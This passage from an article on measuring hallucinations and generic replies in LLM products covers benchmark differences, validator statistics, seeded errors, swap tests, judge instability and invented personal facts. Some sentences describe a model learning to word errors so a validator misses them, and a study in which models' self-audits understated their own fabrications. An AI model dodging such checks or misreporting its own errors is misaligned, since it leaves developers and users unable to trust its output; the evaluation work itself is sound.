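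The current version of the benchmark, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), uses the same requests as before but different judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 85.3% under the old judges, according to LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, and 69.9% under the new ones. Its failure rate doubled, most likely because of the new judges, although the two scores may come from slightly different releases of the model.

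| | Vectara | FACTS Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise an article | Answer questions about a document, summarise it or rewrite it |
| The percentage counts | Summaries with a hallucination | Answers that pass |
| Scored by | One trained detector | Several language models |
| Refusals | Left out | Can fail the eligibility step |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% | 69.0% |

Subtracting Gemini 3 Pro's FACTS score of 69.0% from 100% gives a failure rate of 31%, more than twice its rate at Vectara. Both figures are correct, but they cover different tasks, and some of the FACTS failures may be answers that didn't address the request.

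Model rankings also differ between the benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro missed Vectara's top 25 but came fourth of 15 models on FACTS Grounding, within the margin of error of second place. The Aggregate Digest reported GPT-5.2 in the lead in March 2026 with 76.17%, which may look alarming to someone who expects hallucination rates of a few per cent. Both benchmarks are poor guides for a product that restates a four-field order, so the developer has to measure the product's own rate.

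### From claims to answers

A rate per claim can look much better than the same system's rate per answer. If a share *h* of claims is hallucinated and the errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one error is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of claims in an answer. With a 1% rate per claim and 14 claims, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁴, or about 13%.

The errors may not be independent, since a model that misreads a record is likely to get several claims wrong in the same answer. The share of answers with an error could be anywhere from 1%, if all the errors fall in the same answers, to 14%, if no answer has more than one. The formula gives a figure near the top of that range, so it is better to count faulty answers directly.

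The calculation can also be reversed to estimate the error rate per claim. Suppose a model hallucinates in 13.6% of its summaries. If each summary contains 10 independent claims, about 1.5% of claims are wrong, and with 30 claims, about 0.5% are. So a model that writes longer summaries can rank lower even if its individual claims are more reliable. Vectara publishes each model's average summary length, which helps readers notice this.

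### From flags to errors

Now suppose a validator checks 10,000 claims and flags 5% of them. If *c* is the catch rate and *a* the false-alarm rate, the share of claims it flags is

f = h·c + (1 − h)·a

and solving for the hallucination rate gives

h = (f − a) / (c − a)

With a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, *h* is (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 2.6%. In numbers of claims:

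| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 208 | 52 | 260 |
| Faithful | 292 | 9,448 | 9,740 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Of the 500 flags, 208 (about 42%) are correct. As with HalluGuard, false alarms outnumber the errors caught because most claims are faithful.

If the product drops every flagged claim, 52 hallucinated claims still reach users, or 0.55% of the 9,500 claims shown. For answers that start with 14 independent claims, the share with an error falls from about 31% to about 7%. Dropping every flagged claim also removes 292 faithful ones.

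The estimate of *h* is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate is 4% instead of 3%, the estimate falls from 2.6% to 1.3%, and if it is 2%, the estimate rises to 3.8%. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within about one percentage point takes roughly 1,000 claims that people have confirmed to be faithful. If the formula gives a negative number, the catch and false-alarm rates were probably measured on a different kind of text from the one being checked. VERITYGATE's rejection rates can't be converted to hallucination rates because nobody has measured its catch and false-alarm rates on a suitable sample.

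An error in the catch rate changes the estimate less but matters more for users. If the true catch rate is 60%, *h* is about 3.5%, and the validator misses 140 hallucinated claims instead of 52.

### Whether layers multiply

One way to reduce the 52 is to add another check. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* proposes HALO, a design with six layers of protection, and multiplies the layers' miss rates to get the share of errors that escape. By this rule, two checks that each miss 20% of hallucinated claims together miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so about 10 of the 260 would reach users.

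The rule is correct only if the misses are independent, so that a claim one check misses is no harder than average for the other to catch. Suppose 80% of a shop's hallucinated claims are wrong totals, which both checks always catch, and 20% are sentences such as "your lamp did not ship", which both always miss. Each check misses 20% of the claims, and using both still misses 20%, so all 52 claims still get through.

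If *m₁* and *m₂* are the two miss rates and *r* is the correlation between the misses, the share that both checks miss is

m₁·m₂ + r·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

With *r* = 0 this is the product. With *r* = 0.5 it is 12%, three times as much, and about 31 claims escape. The correlation can also be negative, for example if one check is good at numbers and the other at words. Two such checks can do better than the product, so it helps to choose a second check that catches what the first one misses. Asking the same judge again does very little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes.

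The HALO paper acknowledges part of this problem, that an LLM judge's errors are correlated with those of the model that wrote the text. It relies on rule-based matching to break the correlation. Its experiment on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers with marked hallucinations, measures how well each check ranks the 2,700 test answers by risk, but doesn't test the multiplication. The score it uses is AUROC, the probability that a check rates a random hallucinated answer as riskier than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5.

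| Check | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Matching rules | 0.640 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.846 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge | 0.843 |
| Rules and Claude, averaged | 0.841 |
| Rules and GPT, averaged | 0.837 |

Averaging the rules with a judge made the ranking slightly worse by this measure but slightly improved average precision. The paper sensibly concludes that a plain average is the wrong way to combine the signals. Testing the product rule would require a count of the hallucinated answers that both checks missed, which the paper doesn't report.

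The matching rules would also be a poor way to block hallucinated answers in general text. They caught 84.2% of the hallucinated answers, but only 41.5% of the answers they flagged were hallucinated. Since 65.1% of the answers were clean, these figures imply that blocking every flagged answer would withhold about 71% of all answers, and about 19% of the rest would still contain a hallucination.

Some of HALO's layers don't belong in the product. Its audit log is useful when someone complains, but by then the user has seen the error. Every layer that can block text also adds false alarms. Two checks that each wrongly flag 3% of faithful claims, independently of each other, together flag 5.9%, so the product in the example would lose about 576 faithful claims instead of 292.

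A developer can test whether two checks miss errors independently by running both on the same set of known errors. If each check misses 40 of 200 errors, about 8 should get past both if the misses are independent. If 30 get past both, the second check adds much less protection than it would with independent misses.

### What a small sample can show

All these rates come from samples, and small samples leave a lot of room for luck. In the sensor alarm test, Klymenko rated 46 of 50 explanations as faithful, or 92%. A standard formula for the uncertainty is the *Wilson interval*:

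(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the sample size, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 46 faithful explanations out of 50, the interval runs from about 81% to 97%. If the true share were 81%, a sample of 50 would still contain 46 or more faithful explanations about 3% of the time, so 81% is barely plausible. The true error rate could therefore be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. The interval accounts for random sampling error but not for bias in the rating.

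A sample without errors doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If 1% of answers are faulty, the chance of finding none in 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a 1% rate is still barely plausible after 300 answers without an error. In general, if n answers contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. Supporting a rate below 0.1% would therefore require checking about 3,000 answers and finding no errors.

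These calculations assume that cases are independent. A sample of 300 claims from 20 answers is weaker evidence than one from 300 answers, because one misread record can cause errors throughout an answer.

### Auditing accepted text and planting errors

Reading only the flagged claims shows how many flags are right, but not what the check missed. To find those errors, people have to read a random sample of the text the check accepted. User complaints can't replace that sample because they rarely include errors that users didn't notice.

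In the example above, reviewing all 500 flagged claims would find 208 errors. An audit of 2,000 accepted claims would find about 11 more, which suggests about 52 among all 9,500. The developer could then work out the hallucination rate (260 in 10,000) and the catch rate (208 of 260) without assuming either. These estimates are rough because the audit found only 11 errors, and the catch rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 88%. An audit of only 300 accepted claims would be even less reliable, since it would find no errors about 19% of the time. Reviewers should get flagged and accepted claims mixed together, without the validator's verdicts, so that the verdicts don't influence them.

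Errors are rare in accepted text, so measuring the catch rate takes less work with *seeded errors*, which a developer adds on purpose. For the shop, the developer could take 200 correct messages and change one thing in each, such as the total, the date, or "shipped" to "did not ship". The altered messages then go through the validator but are never sent to customers. If the validator flags 160 of the 200, the catch rate is 80%, with an interval of 74% to 85%.

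Language models can plant the errors. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025), in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges*, took correct answers to 100 questions and had a model write a faithful paraphrase and four increasingly wrong versions of each. In one answer, the model changed the date of the American Declaration of Independence from 4 July 1776 to 5 August 1776, then to 5 August 1781. For 20 of the questions, two people compared model-written versions with versions written by a human expert, and in 85% of the comparisons there was no clear difference in quality.

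Gharsallah and colleagues then tested whether the scores from several checks fell as the errors accumulated. A method that splits each answer into claims and compares them with a reference tracked the errors better than LLM judges did. But a validator's score can drop when a planted error changes the year and still stay above the acceptance threshold, so the developer has to count how many planted errors the validator rejects.

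The mix of planted errors also affects the measured catch rate. If the validator catches all of 100 wrong totals and 60 of 100 wrong statements in words, its overall catch rate is 80%. But if the model's real mistakes are nearly all in words, the relevant rate is closer to 60%. It is best to report the catch rate for each kind of error separately and to base the planted errors on ones found in audits, since detectors can perform very differently on artificial and natural errors.

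### When the model changes

A new model or prompt can change the catch and false-alarm rates, so the share of flagged claims can be misleading even if it stays the same. Suppose a new model hallucinates in 5% of claims instead of 2.6%, but words its errors so that the check catches only 43% of them. With the same false-alarm rate, the share of flagged claims is

0.05 × 0.43 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 5%

which is exactly what it was before. A dashboard would show no change, while the number of hallucinated claims reaching users rose from 52 to 285 in every 10,000 checked.

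An increase in flags is ambiguous too. If the share of claims flagged goes from 5% to 6%, the hallucination rate may have risen to 3.9%, or the new model may use more phrases such as "just under $85", raising the false-alarm rate to 4%. The developer can tell which by rerunning the planted errors and auditing a fresh sample of the new model's text.

HALO addresses drift by monitoring quality scores continuously and testing any fix on a fixed set of cases. A fix that passes gets a small share of live traffic, such as 10%, and the system withdraws it automatically if the scores fall. This is a good procedure, but it needs large samples to detect small changes. The 50 cases in the paper's invented insurance example are enough to notice a fall in the hallucination rate from 28% to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2.6% to 3.6%, someone would have to label about 4,700 claims from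 each version.

Changing the judge can also change the measured rate. When Google replaced the judges for FACTS Grounding, scores fell sharply on the same requests. A developer who changes the judge should keep a set of old outputs and score them with both judges. Otherwise, a drop in scores caused by a stricter judge will look like a decline in the model.

### A production rate that its authors published

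Rates from live products are rare, and companies often publish them without the details needed to interpret them. Adamo Software's *How we reduced LLM hallucination to under 1%* describes a travel booking system whose rate reportedly fell from about 4% to under 1%. One model call chooses which data tools to use, and another writes the reply from the results. The system then checks the reply in three ways:

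- Code compares prices and times with the data.
- A similarity measure compares features, such as a pool or a spa, with the hotel's list.
- A cheaper model looks for any other unsupported claims.

After two failed attempts, the customer gets a template. Adamo Software credits the separate calls with reducing the rate from about 4% to 2%, and the checks with the rest. These are its figures after 60 days of live use:

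| Kind of hallucination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | about 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Times and dates | about 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Features and policies | about 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Reviews and ratings | not given | 0% |

The post doesn't state how many replies the company examined, how it chose them, or who decided what counted as a hallucination. The last omission matters most because, if the rate comes from the pipeline's own checks, it leaves out every error they missed, and the real rate could be much higher. The post also mentions several products without making clear whether the figures come from one of them.

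The combined rate also covers "all conversation turns", which presumably include greetings and questions that contain no facts. If only half the turns state facts, an overall rate of 0.8% means that 1.6% of the turns that do contain an error. A customer who needs eight turns to make a booking would see at least one error about 6% of the time, if errors are independent. However, most of the remaining errors are reportedly harmless, such as "ocean view" for "sea view", and many people wouldn't count them as errors.

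The published code, which may differ from the production code, has gaps that could hide errors. It extracts percentages from the reply but never compares them with the data. If the data contains no list of features for a hotel, the similarity check returns no violations, so an invented rooftop pool would pass unless the cheaper model flagged it. The rate for reviews and ratings is 0% because the company stopped the model from mentioning them, which is reasonable but reduces errors by giving customers less information.

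The system may well have improved, since code that compares every price with the data should catch most wrong prices. The "under 1%" figure is harder to accept without a sample size. If the company found 4 errors in 500 random turns, the rate would be 0.8%, with an interval from 0.3% to 2.0%. Even with 40 errors in 5,000 turns, the interval would run from 0.6% to 1.1%.

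## Testing whether feedback on research papers is generic

A hallucination rate can fall because a model makes fewer mistakes or because it makes fewer claims that could be wrong. To tell these apart, a developer has to test whether the answers depend on the case. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, ran such a test on comments about scientific papers. The risk of generic comments is high because advice such as "test the method on more datasets" is rarely false for any paper.

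### Swapping the papers

The comments came from GPT-4, which is long outdated, but the method is still useful. GPT-4 read roughly the first 6,500 tokens of each paper and wrote reasons for accepting it, reasons for rejecting it and suggestions. The test covered 3,096 papers from Nature and its sister journals and 1,709 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. All of them had published human reviews. The comparison worked like this:

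1. GPT-4 extracted the separate criticisms from its own feedback and from each human review.
2. It looked for pairs of criticisms that made the same point and rated their similarity from 5 to 10. Only pairs rated 7 or higher counted as matches.
3. Software calculated the *hit rate*, the share of GPT-4's comments that matched one in the human review.
4. Software then shuffled the feedback, so that GPT-4's comments on one paper met the human reviews of another, and calculated the hit rate again.

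The null hypothesis was that GPT-4 mostly writes generic feedback. If so, its comments on a paper should match reviews of a different paper about as often as reviews of the same paper.

| Papers | Right paper | Another paper | Two human reviewers, same paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature journals | 30.85% | 0.43% | 28.58% |
| ICLR | 39.23% | 3.91% | 35.25% |

The hit rate fell almost to zero, which rules out the null hypothesis. Matching errors can't explain such a large drop. When people checked 12,035 pairs of comments, 77.7% of the software's matches were correct, and it had found 87.8% of the true matches.

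For the Nature journals, the other paper always came from the same journal and the same broad field, such as biological sciences. Without this restriction, comments on a gene study might fail to match the reviews of a laser study only because the subjects differ. These fields are still very broad, and ICLR papers resemble each other more, which is probably why a tenth of the overlap remained after the shuffle at ICLR.

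### Generic comments that the shuffle misses

The shuffle can badly underestimate how many comments are generic, because it counts only comments that a human reviewer also made. Suppose GPT-4 writes ten comments on a paper. Three identify faults that a reviewer also found, and seven are generic remarks that reviewers don't bother to make. The hit rate is 30% when the comments are compared with reviews of the right paper and 0% when they are compared with reviews of another. These rates are almost the same as the Nature result, even though 70% of the comments are generic.

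GPT-4 did make some kinds of remark that people rarely make. In the ICLR sample, it commented on the implications of the research about seven times as often as the human reviewers did. The experiment shows that not all of the feedback was generic, but it doesn't show how much was. Measuring that requires judging each comment individually. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) cites a comparison in which 60% of GPT-4's comments were generic, and a system of several cooperating models reduced this to 29%. These figures are consistent with the experiment's result.

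A generic comment can also go undetected if it mentions the paper's topic. "Test the method on more protein datasets" probably won't match "test the method on more image datasets", so the shuffle would count it as specific. Swapping feedback between two papers on the same problem would be a harder test.

### What newer models do

Nobody seems to have published an exact replication with a current model. Liang's August 2026 dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, presents the same GPT-4 results. But several other studies from 2026 answer parts of the question.

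In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) extracted the problems raised in ICLR reviews. Two reviews of the same paper shared 12.0% of their problems in the 2026 round and 21.3% in the 2027 round, while reviews of different papers shared only 0.2% and 0.1%. A detector flagged 45% of the reviews in the first round and 63% in the second as written or edited by AI, so many of them involved current models. However, two criticisms counted as the same problem only if they concerned the same element of the paper. A complaint about missing experiments would therefore hardly ever match across papers, so the low overlap between reviews of different papers is weak evidence that the reviews were specific.

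Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. They generated reviews of 60 ICLR papers and converted these and the human reviews to *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and style. The average similarity between reviews of different papers was 0.470 for human reviewers, 0.553 for Claude and 0.646 for GPT-5.1. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" for 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the real ICLR reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

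This comparison probably exaggerates how generic the models' reviews are, because thousands of people wrote the human reviews, while each model generated its reviews from one set of instructions. A person who reviewed 60 papers would repeat phrases too. The gap was much smaller in the reviews that ICLR actually received, where many people used AI in their own ways. The similarity was 0.486 among fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 among the others.

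*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon et al., 2026) provides the best evidence that a current model can write specific criticism. In the study, 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. A remark that fits any paper would be unlikely to score well on significance and evidence. The instructions helped by limiting the model to five criticisms per paper and requiring quotes to support each one. A product with looser instructions may produce vaguer criticism.

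Numbers can be generic as well. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, had three models score 50 ICLR papers:

| Reviewer | Average score, accepted papers | Average score, rejected papers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.18 | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 6.41 |
| Qwen3 | 7.95 | 7.86 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.00 | 8.03 |

Llama's scores did not correlate with those of the human reviewers (−0.01), so exchanging its scores between papers would hardly change how well they matched the human scores. GPT-5's scores correlated moderately with the human scores (0.62).

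### A swap test for other products

The shuffle needs human reviews for comparison, which most products don't have. A developer can instead test whether a reader can tell which record a text came from. Suppose a sleep app has these records for five nights:

| Night | Sleep | HRV against baseline | Logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 h 50 min | 17% lower | Alcohol |
| B | 5 h 40 min | 3% lower | Nothing |
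| C | 8 h 10 min | 12% higher | Nothing |
| D | 6 h 55 min | 15% lower | Fever |
| E | 7 h 45 min | 2% higher | Stress |

The reader gets one report and has to pick which of five nights it describes. "Your body needs time to recover, and a regular bedtime will help" could describe any of them, so the reader will guess right 20% of the time. "Your HRV was well below normal after you had been drinking" fits only night A.

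Suppose the developer tests 50 reports from each of two versions of the app, and the reader chooses among five candidate nights for each report. The reader picks the right night for 12 of the first version's reports (24%) and 46 of the second's (92%). Guessing would give 12 or more correct answers about 29% of the time, so there is no sign that the first version's reports depend on the night. Guessing becomes an unlikely explanation at 16 or more correct answers.

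Part of any score comes from lucky guesses. If the reader recognises a share *s* of the reports and guesses the rest among *k* records, the accuracy *a* is

a = s + (1 − s)/k

and therefore

s = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

For the two versions, *s* is 5% and 90%.

Before the test, the developer should remove names, dates and order numbers that would reveal the matching record. "Order 4417 is on its way" is easy to match to its record but is no more informative than the version without the number. Using similar records makes the test harder, so it detects vagueness that an easier test would miss. For example, night A is harder to tell from night D than from night C.

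The swap test doesn't check faithfulness. A report that wrongly gives the fall in HRV on night A as 27% would still be easy to match to that night because it mentions the alcohol. The developer therefore needs a validator to check the number, as well as the swap test to check that the report is specific to the night.

### A real swap test on exam feedback

Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on a mathematics entrance exam for engineering students in Belgium. Gemini 3.8 Flash decided which marking criteria each handwritten answer met and wrote a paragraph of feedback, while code added up the points. Schaus and Ronval then gave the same model one student's answer and several paragraphs of feedback, only one of which was written for that answer, and had it rank the paragraphs by how well they fitted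 the answer.

For 442 answers to a trigonometry question, the model ranked the right feedback first 95.9% of the time with two candidates and 89.6% with five, compared with 50% and 20% for guessing. By the formula above, it recognised about 87% of the feedback with five candidates. In 38 of the 46 errors in that version, it ranked the right feedback second. The errors were mostly on nearly complete solutions that closely resembled each other, where similar feedback is reasonable.

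The model that wrote the feedback was also the reader, but style could not reveal the right paragraph because the model had written all the candidates. The bigger weakness is that the model saw one answer and several paragraphs, so it can succeed by elimination. Suppose the right feedback is "Good start, but check your calculations" and the other four paragraphs describe mistakes the student didn't make. The model can pick the generic paragraph because it is the only one that isn't wrong. The test would still detect a system that wrote only generic feedback, but it could miss a minority of generic paragraphs. Showing one paragraph with five students' answers avoids this, because generic feedback then fits several of them.

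The same approach also works with swapped user profiles, for products that personalise their answers.

### Cheaper detectors and how they fail

A swap test needs a reader and several records for every text. For simpler daily monitoring, a developer could count how many texts include a value from the source, as Klymenko did with measurements in alarm explanations. But a text can pass this check by including an irrelevant number. "You slept 7 hours 50 minutes, and a regular bedtime will help" contains a correct value, but the advice is the same for every night.

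Another option is to compare each new text with earlier ones and flag close matches. This wrongly flags texts about cases that are alike. If two customers order the same lamp on the same day, they should get nearly the same message. It is better to compare the records too and flag a pair only if the texts are alike but the relevant facts differ.

Lists of stock phrases take little effort to use and are easy to understand. Fichtl and colleagues searched for phrases of praise such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution" and found them in 47 of Llama's 50 ICLR reviews, compared with 44 of 192 human ones. Such a list can reveal one model's habits, but it misses paraphrases. For example, a list that includes "a regular bedtime" won't match "try to go to bed at the same time every night". It can also wrongly flag specific text, because "how does the method handle" may introduce a question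 that only makes sense for one paper.

Researchers who built chatbots had this problem long before current models, because their systems tended to answer "I don't know" to everything. Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, introduced a measure now called *distinct-n*:

distinct-n = number of different n-word sequences / total number of words

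If a shop sends "Your order is on its way" to five customers, the messages contain 30 words but only six different ones, so distinct-1 is 0.2. The measure can show that a set of messages is repetitive. But it doesn't depend on the input, so the score would stay the same if software sent every message to the wrong customer. The score also tends to fall as text is added, because common words recur.

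The same paper has a better idea for judging a single reply:

score = log p(reply | input) − λ · log p(reply)

Here p is the probability that a model assigns to the reply, with and without the input, and λ sets how strongly the formula penalises replies that are likely anyway. "I don't know" is likely after almost any input, so it scores badly. *Do Stop Me Now* (Kainan and Zychlinski, 2025) describes a similar, more recent method, which shuffles inputs and outputs and looks for words that remain predictable, since these are probably boilerplate. This is close to an automatic swap test, but it requires access to a model's probabilities.

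### Asking a judge whether a reply is specific

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google asked people whether each chatbot reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. They added the second question because vague replies did well on the first. People judged that 70% of replies made sense from a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok", compared with 62% from DialoGPT, a real chatbot.

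Developers now often put the second question to an LLM judge. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) found that the answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. Five models judged chatbot replies using five versions of a yes-or-no question, which people had confirmed asked for essentially the same judgement. Agreement between the versions averaged 0.39 on a kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It ranged from 0.23 for Llama 3.3 to 0.55 for GPT-4o.

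For comparison, repeated runs with identical wording agreed at 0.89 across the judging tasks in the study, and people who worked from the reworded instructions agreed at 0.80. The 0.89 required a setting that removes nearly all randomness from the model's output. With a more typical setting, repeated runs with identical wording agreed at only 0.39. The five models are not the newest, but a smaller test with GPT-5.1 suggests that some of the instability remains.

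The study also found that, for yes-or-no questions in general, the original wording gave the same verdict as the majority of the five versions in 94.7% of cases. Subasic and colleagues therefore consider it unnecessary to combine several wordings for such questions. That is risky advice for someone looking for rare generic replies. Suppose two wordings each label 5 of 100 replies as generic, but only two of these are the same:

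| | Wording 2: specific | Wording 2: generic |
|---|---|---|
| Wording 1: specific | 92 | 3 |
| Wording 1: generic | 3 | 2 |

The wordings agree on 94 of the 100 replies. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. The high overall agreement is not very reassuring, because the second wording confirms only two of the five replies the developer wanted to find.

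Combining several wordings helps somewhat. In one set of chatbot replies, averaging all five raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.55, from 0.47 with the original wording alone. This takes five model calls per reply instead of one, but Subasic and colleagues cut the number to about two by predicting which verdicts needed checking.

A judge may also give high scores to text that only looks thorough. In Fichtl and colleagues' study, GPT-5 rated Qwen3's ICLR reviews at 5.8 out of 7 and the human reviews at 3.5, even though Qwen3's own scores barely distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones. Using the judge as the reader in a swap test is safer because each question then has a known answer, so the developer can measure how often the judge is right.

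### Refusals and greetings are a separate problem

Replies such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" and "You're welcome!" would also fit many conversations, but they aren't presented as answers to a question about the case. Kainan and Zychlinski, of the software company JFrog, built a classifier that recognises such replies before the model has written them. They aim to save money by stopping the model early or passing the request to a cheaper one.

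A model assigns a probability to every possible first token before it writes anything. "Sorry" becomes more likely when the model is about to refuse, and "You" when the user has just said thank you. The classifier takes the logarithms of these probabilities, finds the three most similar chats in a collection of about 3,000 labelled ones, and assigns the new chat to the most common class among them. The four classes are refusals, thanks, greetings and ordinary conversation.

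Accuracy ranged from 97.4% for GPT-4o to 99.8% for two small reasoning models, even though GPT-4o provides only its 20 most likely tokens. These figures may be a little too high because the researchers built 500 thank-you chats from only 250 messages, so the same message could appear in both the labelled collection and the test. Requests with missing information, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" without a sentence, looked similar to refusals. Developers of other products could use this similarity to detect when a record never reached the model.

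The classifier can't detect a generic answer about an order. "Your order is on its way" and "Your desk lamp and bulbs shipped on 3 December" both start with "Your", and the classifier counts both as ordinary conversation. A developer should also count refusals separately from generic answers, because the fixes differ. A rise in refusals may mean that a data tool has failed, while a rise in generic answers may mean that the model has learned to avoid the validator.

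### Why satisfied users are poor evidence

In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and later handed each a description supposedly drawn from the results. All the descriptions were identical, and most of the statements came from an astrology book. On average, the students rated the accuracy of their description at about 4.3 out of 5. People readily accept a vague description as a good account of themselves in particular, which psychologists call the *Forer effect* or *Barnum effect*.

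Feedback on a paper can cause the same reaction. An author who reads "the evaluation could be broader" will think of the experiment they ran out of time for, and may credit the model with noticing it even though they supplied that detail themselves.

Liang and colleagues also surveyed 308 researchers who had received GPT-4's feedback on their own papers. Of these, 57.4% found it helpful or very helpful, but only 31.3% thought it at least as specific as comments from peer reviewers, and some complained that it was vague. The helpfulness ratings may be accurate, but they can't show whether the model's comments depended on the paper, because a generic reminder can also be useful. Similarly, people in the retirement study by Shymanski and colleagues found uninformative explanations as satisfying as useful ones.

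Ratings are more informative with a control group. In a test with volunteers who know that some reports may be swapped, half could receive their own report and half someone else's. If both groups give an average rating of 4.3, the ratings don't measure how specific the reports are. If the swapped reports average 2.1 instead, the volunteers can tell the difference. Swapping reports would be unacceptable with real medical or financial advice, and private details would have to be removed from real users' reports before they were swapped.

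### When a standard answer is correct

Some answers should be the same for everyone. If a shop accepts returns on all orders for 30 days, every customer who asks about the return period should get that answer. A safety warning should usually keep its approved wording, and "no conditions logged" is the right entry for every shift whose log has none. A specificity check that rejected these texts would push the model to add irrelevant and possibly false details.

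The answer should change when the relevant facts change. "All steps are correct" is good feedback for two students with perfect solutions, but not for a third who forgot a negative root. In a swap test, the developer should choose records that call for different answers, and accept any record for which the text would be equally right. For example, a question about delivery needs orders with different delivery statuses, while a question about the returns policy doesn't belong in the test. A fixed text that someone has checked is better for such questions, because using a model adds only the risk of a worse answer.

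## Personalised answers that invent facts about the user

A developer who finds a product's answers generic may tell the model to be more specific. If the model has little information about the user, it may comply by inventing facts. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured how often this happens when a model has only three facts to work with.

### Three facts and six requests

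The test used 150 fictional users. Each had a profile of 15 attributes, but the models saw only three statements. One user worked as a software engineer at a Seattle startup, had been rock climbing at the weekend, and had a cat that had knocked over their coffee. The prompt told the model to use what it knew and to "be specific and personalized". The user then made six requests:

- write a dating profile
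- plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city
- write a letter of recommendation for a new job
- choose a birthday gift for up to $100
- describe the user's home
- say what stresses the user most

Twelve models answered every request for every user. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted each claim about the user from the answers, 143,616 in total, and put it in one of four classes:

| Class | Claim | What the user had said |
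|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Enjoys rock climbing | Went climbing at the weekend |
| Reasonable | Might be a night owl | Was still watching anime at 4 a.m. |
| Stereotype | Has a modern, functional home | Is a software engineer |
| Fabricated | Wants to meet someone who shares their passion for adventure | Went climbing and has a cat |

Stereotypes and fabrications count as unsupported. The judge also saw the full profile, but it had to mark a guess about the user as unsupported even if the profile confirmed it. The promised Saturday delivery in the order message was also a guess.

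### How much the models made up

On average, 41.6% of the claims were unsupported. An answer contained about 13 claims, so five or six of them had no basis in what the user had said. The table shows the average for each request and the models with the lowest and highest overall rates:

| Request | All 12 models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 57.8% | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| Letter of recommendation | 48.2% | 41.3% | 56.4% |
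| Source of stress | 39.8% | 34.3% | 45.3% |
| Weekend plan | 38.7% | 34.4% | 46.1% |
| Dating profile | 28.5% | 23.2% | 37.6% |
| Birthday gift | 27.0% | 21.8% | 34.2% |
| Overall | 41.6% | 35.1% | 48.7% |

Whether an answer invented facts depended more on the request than on the model. One of the three facts, that the person climbs, is enough to choose a gift such as a chalk bag. A letter of recommendation needs achievements, and the models invented some, such as having "mentored junior colleagues".

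The scoring was harsh in some ways. The user asked what the model *thought* their home looked like, which invites a guess. The judge also counted claims implied by the request, such as that someone who wants a weekend plan is planning a trip. Excluding such claims would lower the rates, but Sun and colleagues did not calculate by how much.

Every prompt included the instruction to be specific, so the test doesn't show how much of the invention that instruction caused. The task does seem to matter. When Sun and colleagues asked the models only to list what they could reasonably infer from the three facts, the judge found just 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims incorrect, although "incorrect" may not mean the same as "unsupported".

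One person checked the judge by labelling 400 claims, 100 from each class, without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with the judge on whether a claim had support in 95% of cases, rejecting 14 of the 200 claims it had accepted and accepting 6 of the 200 it had rejected. Adjusted for how common each class was, these labels imply that about 46% of all claims were unsupported, so the judge was probably a little lenient. The person did not check whether the judge had extracted every claim. Nobody repeated the test with a judge from another company, which matters because Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from the judge's company, had the second-lowest rate.

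### Why the models' own audits misled

After each answer, the model that wrote it listed its own claims and sorted them into the same four classes. These are the unsupported shares according to the models themselves and the judge:

| Model | Own audit | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.2% | 35.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

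The model with the lowest self-reported rate invented the most, so that rate would have misled a developer choosing between models. This is probably because Qwen3-8B labels most of its own guesses as reasonable, while Kimi applies the labels strictly. If so, the self-reported rate depends more on how strictly a model labels claims than on how many it invents. The audits also covered different sets of claims. GPT-5.5 identified about 34 in a typical answer of its own, while the judge identified 12.

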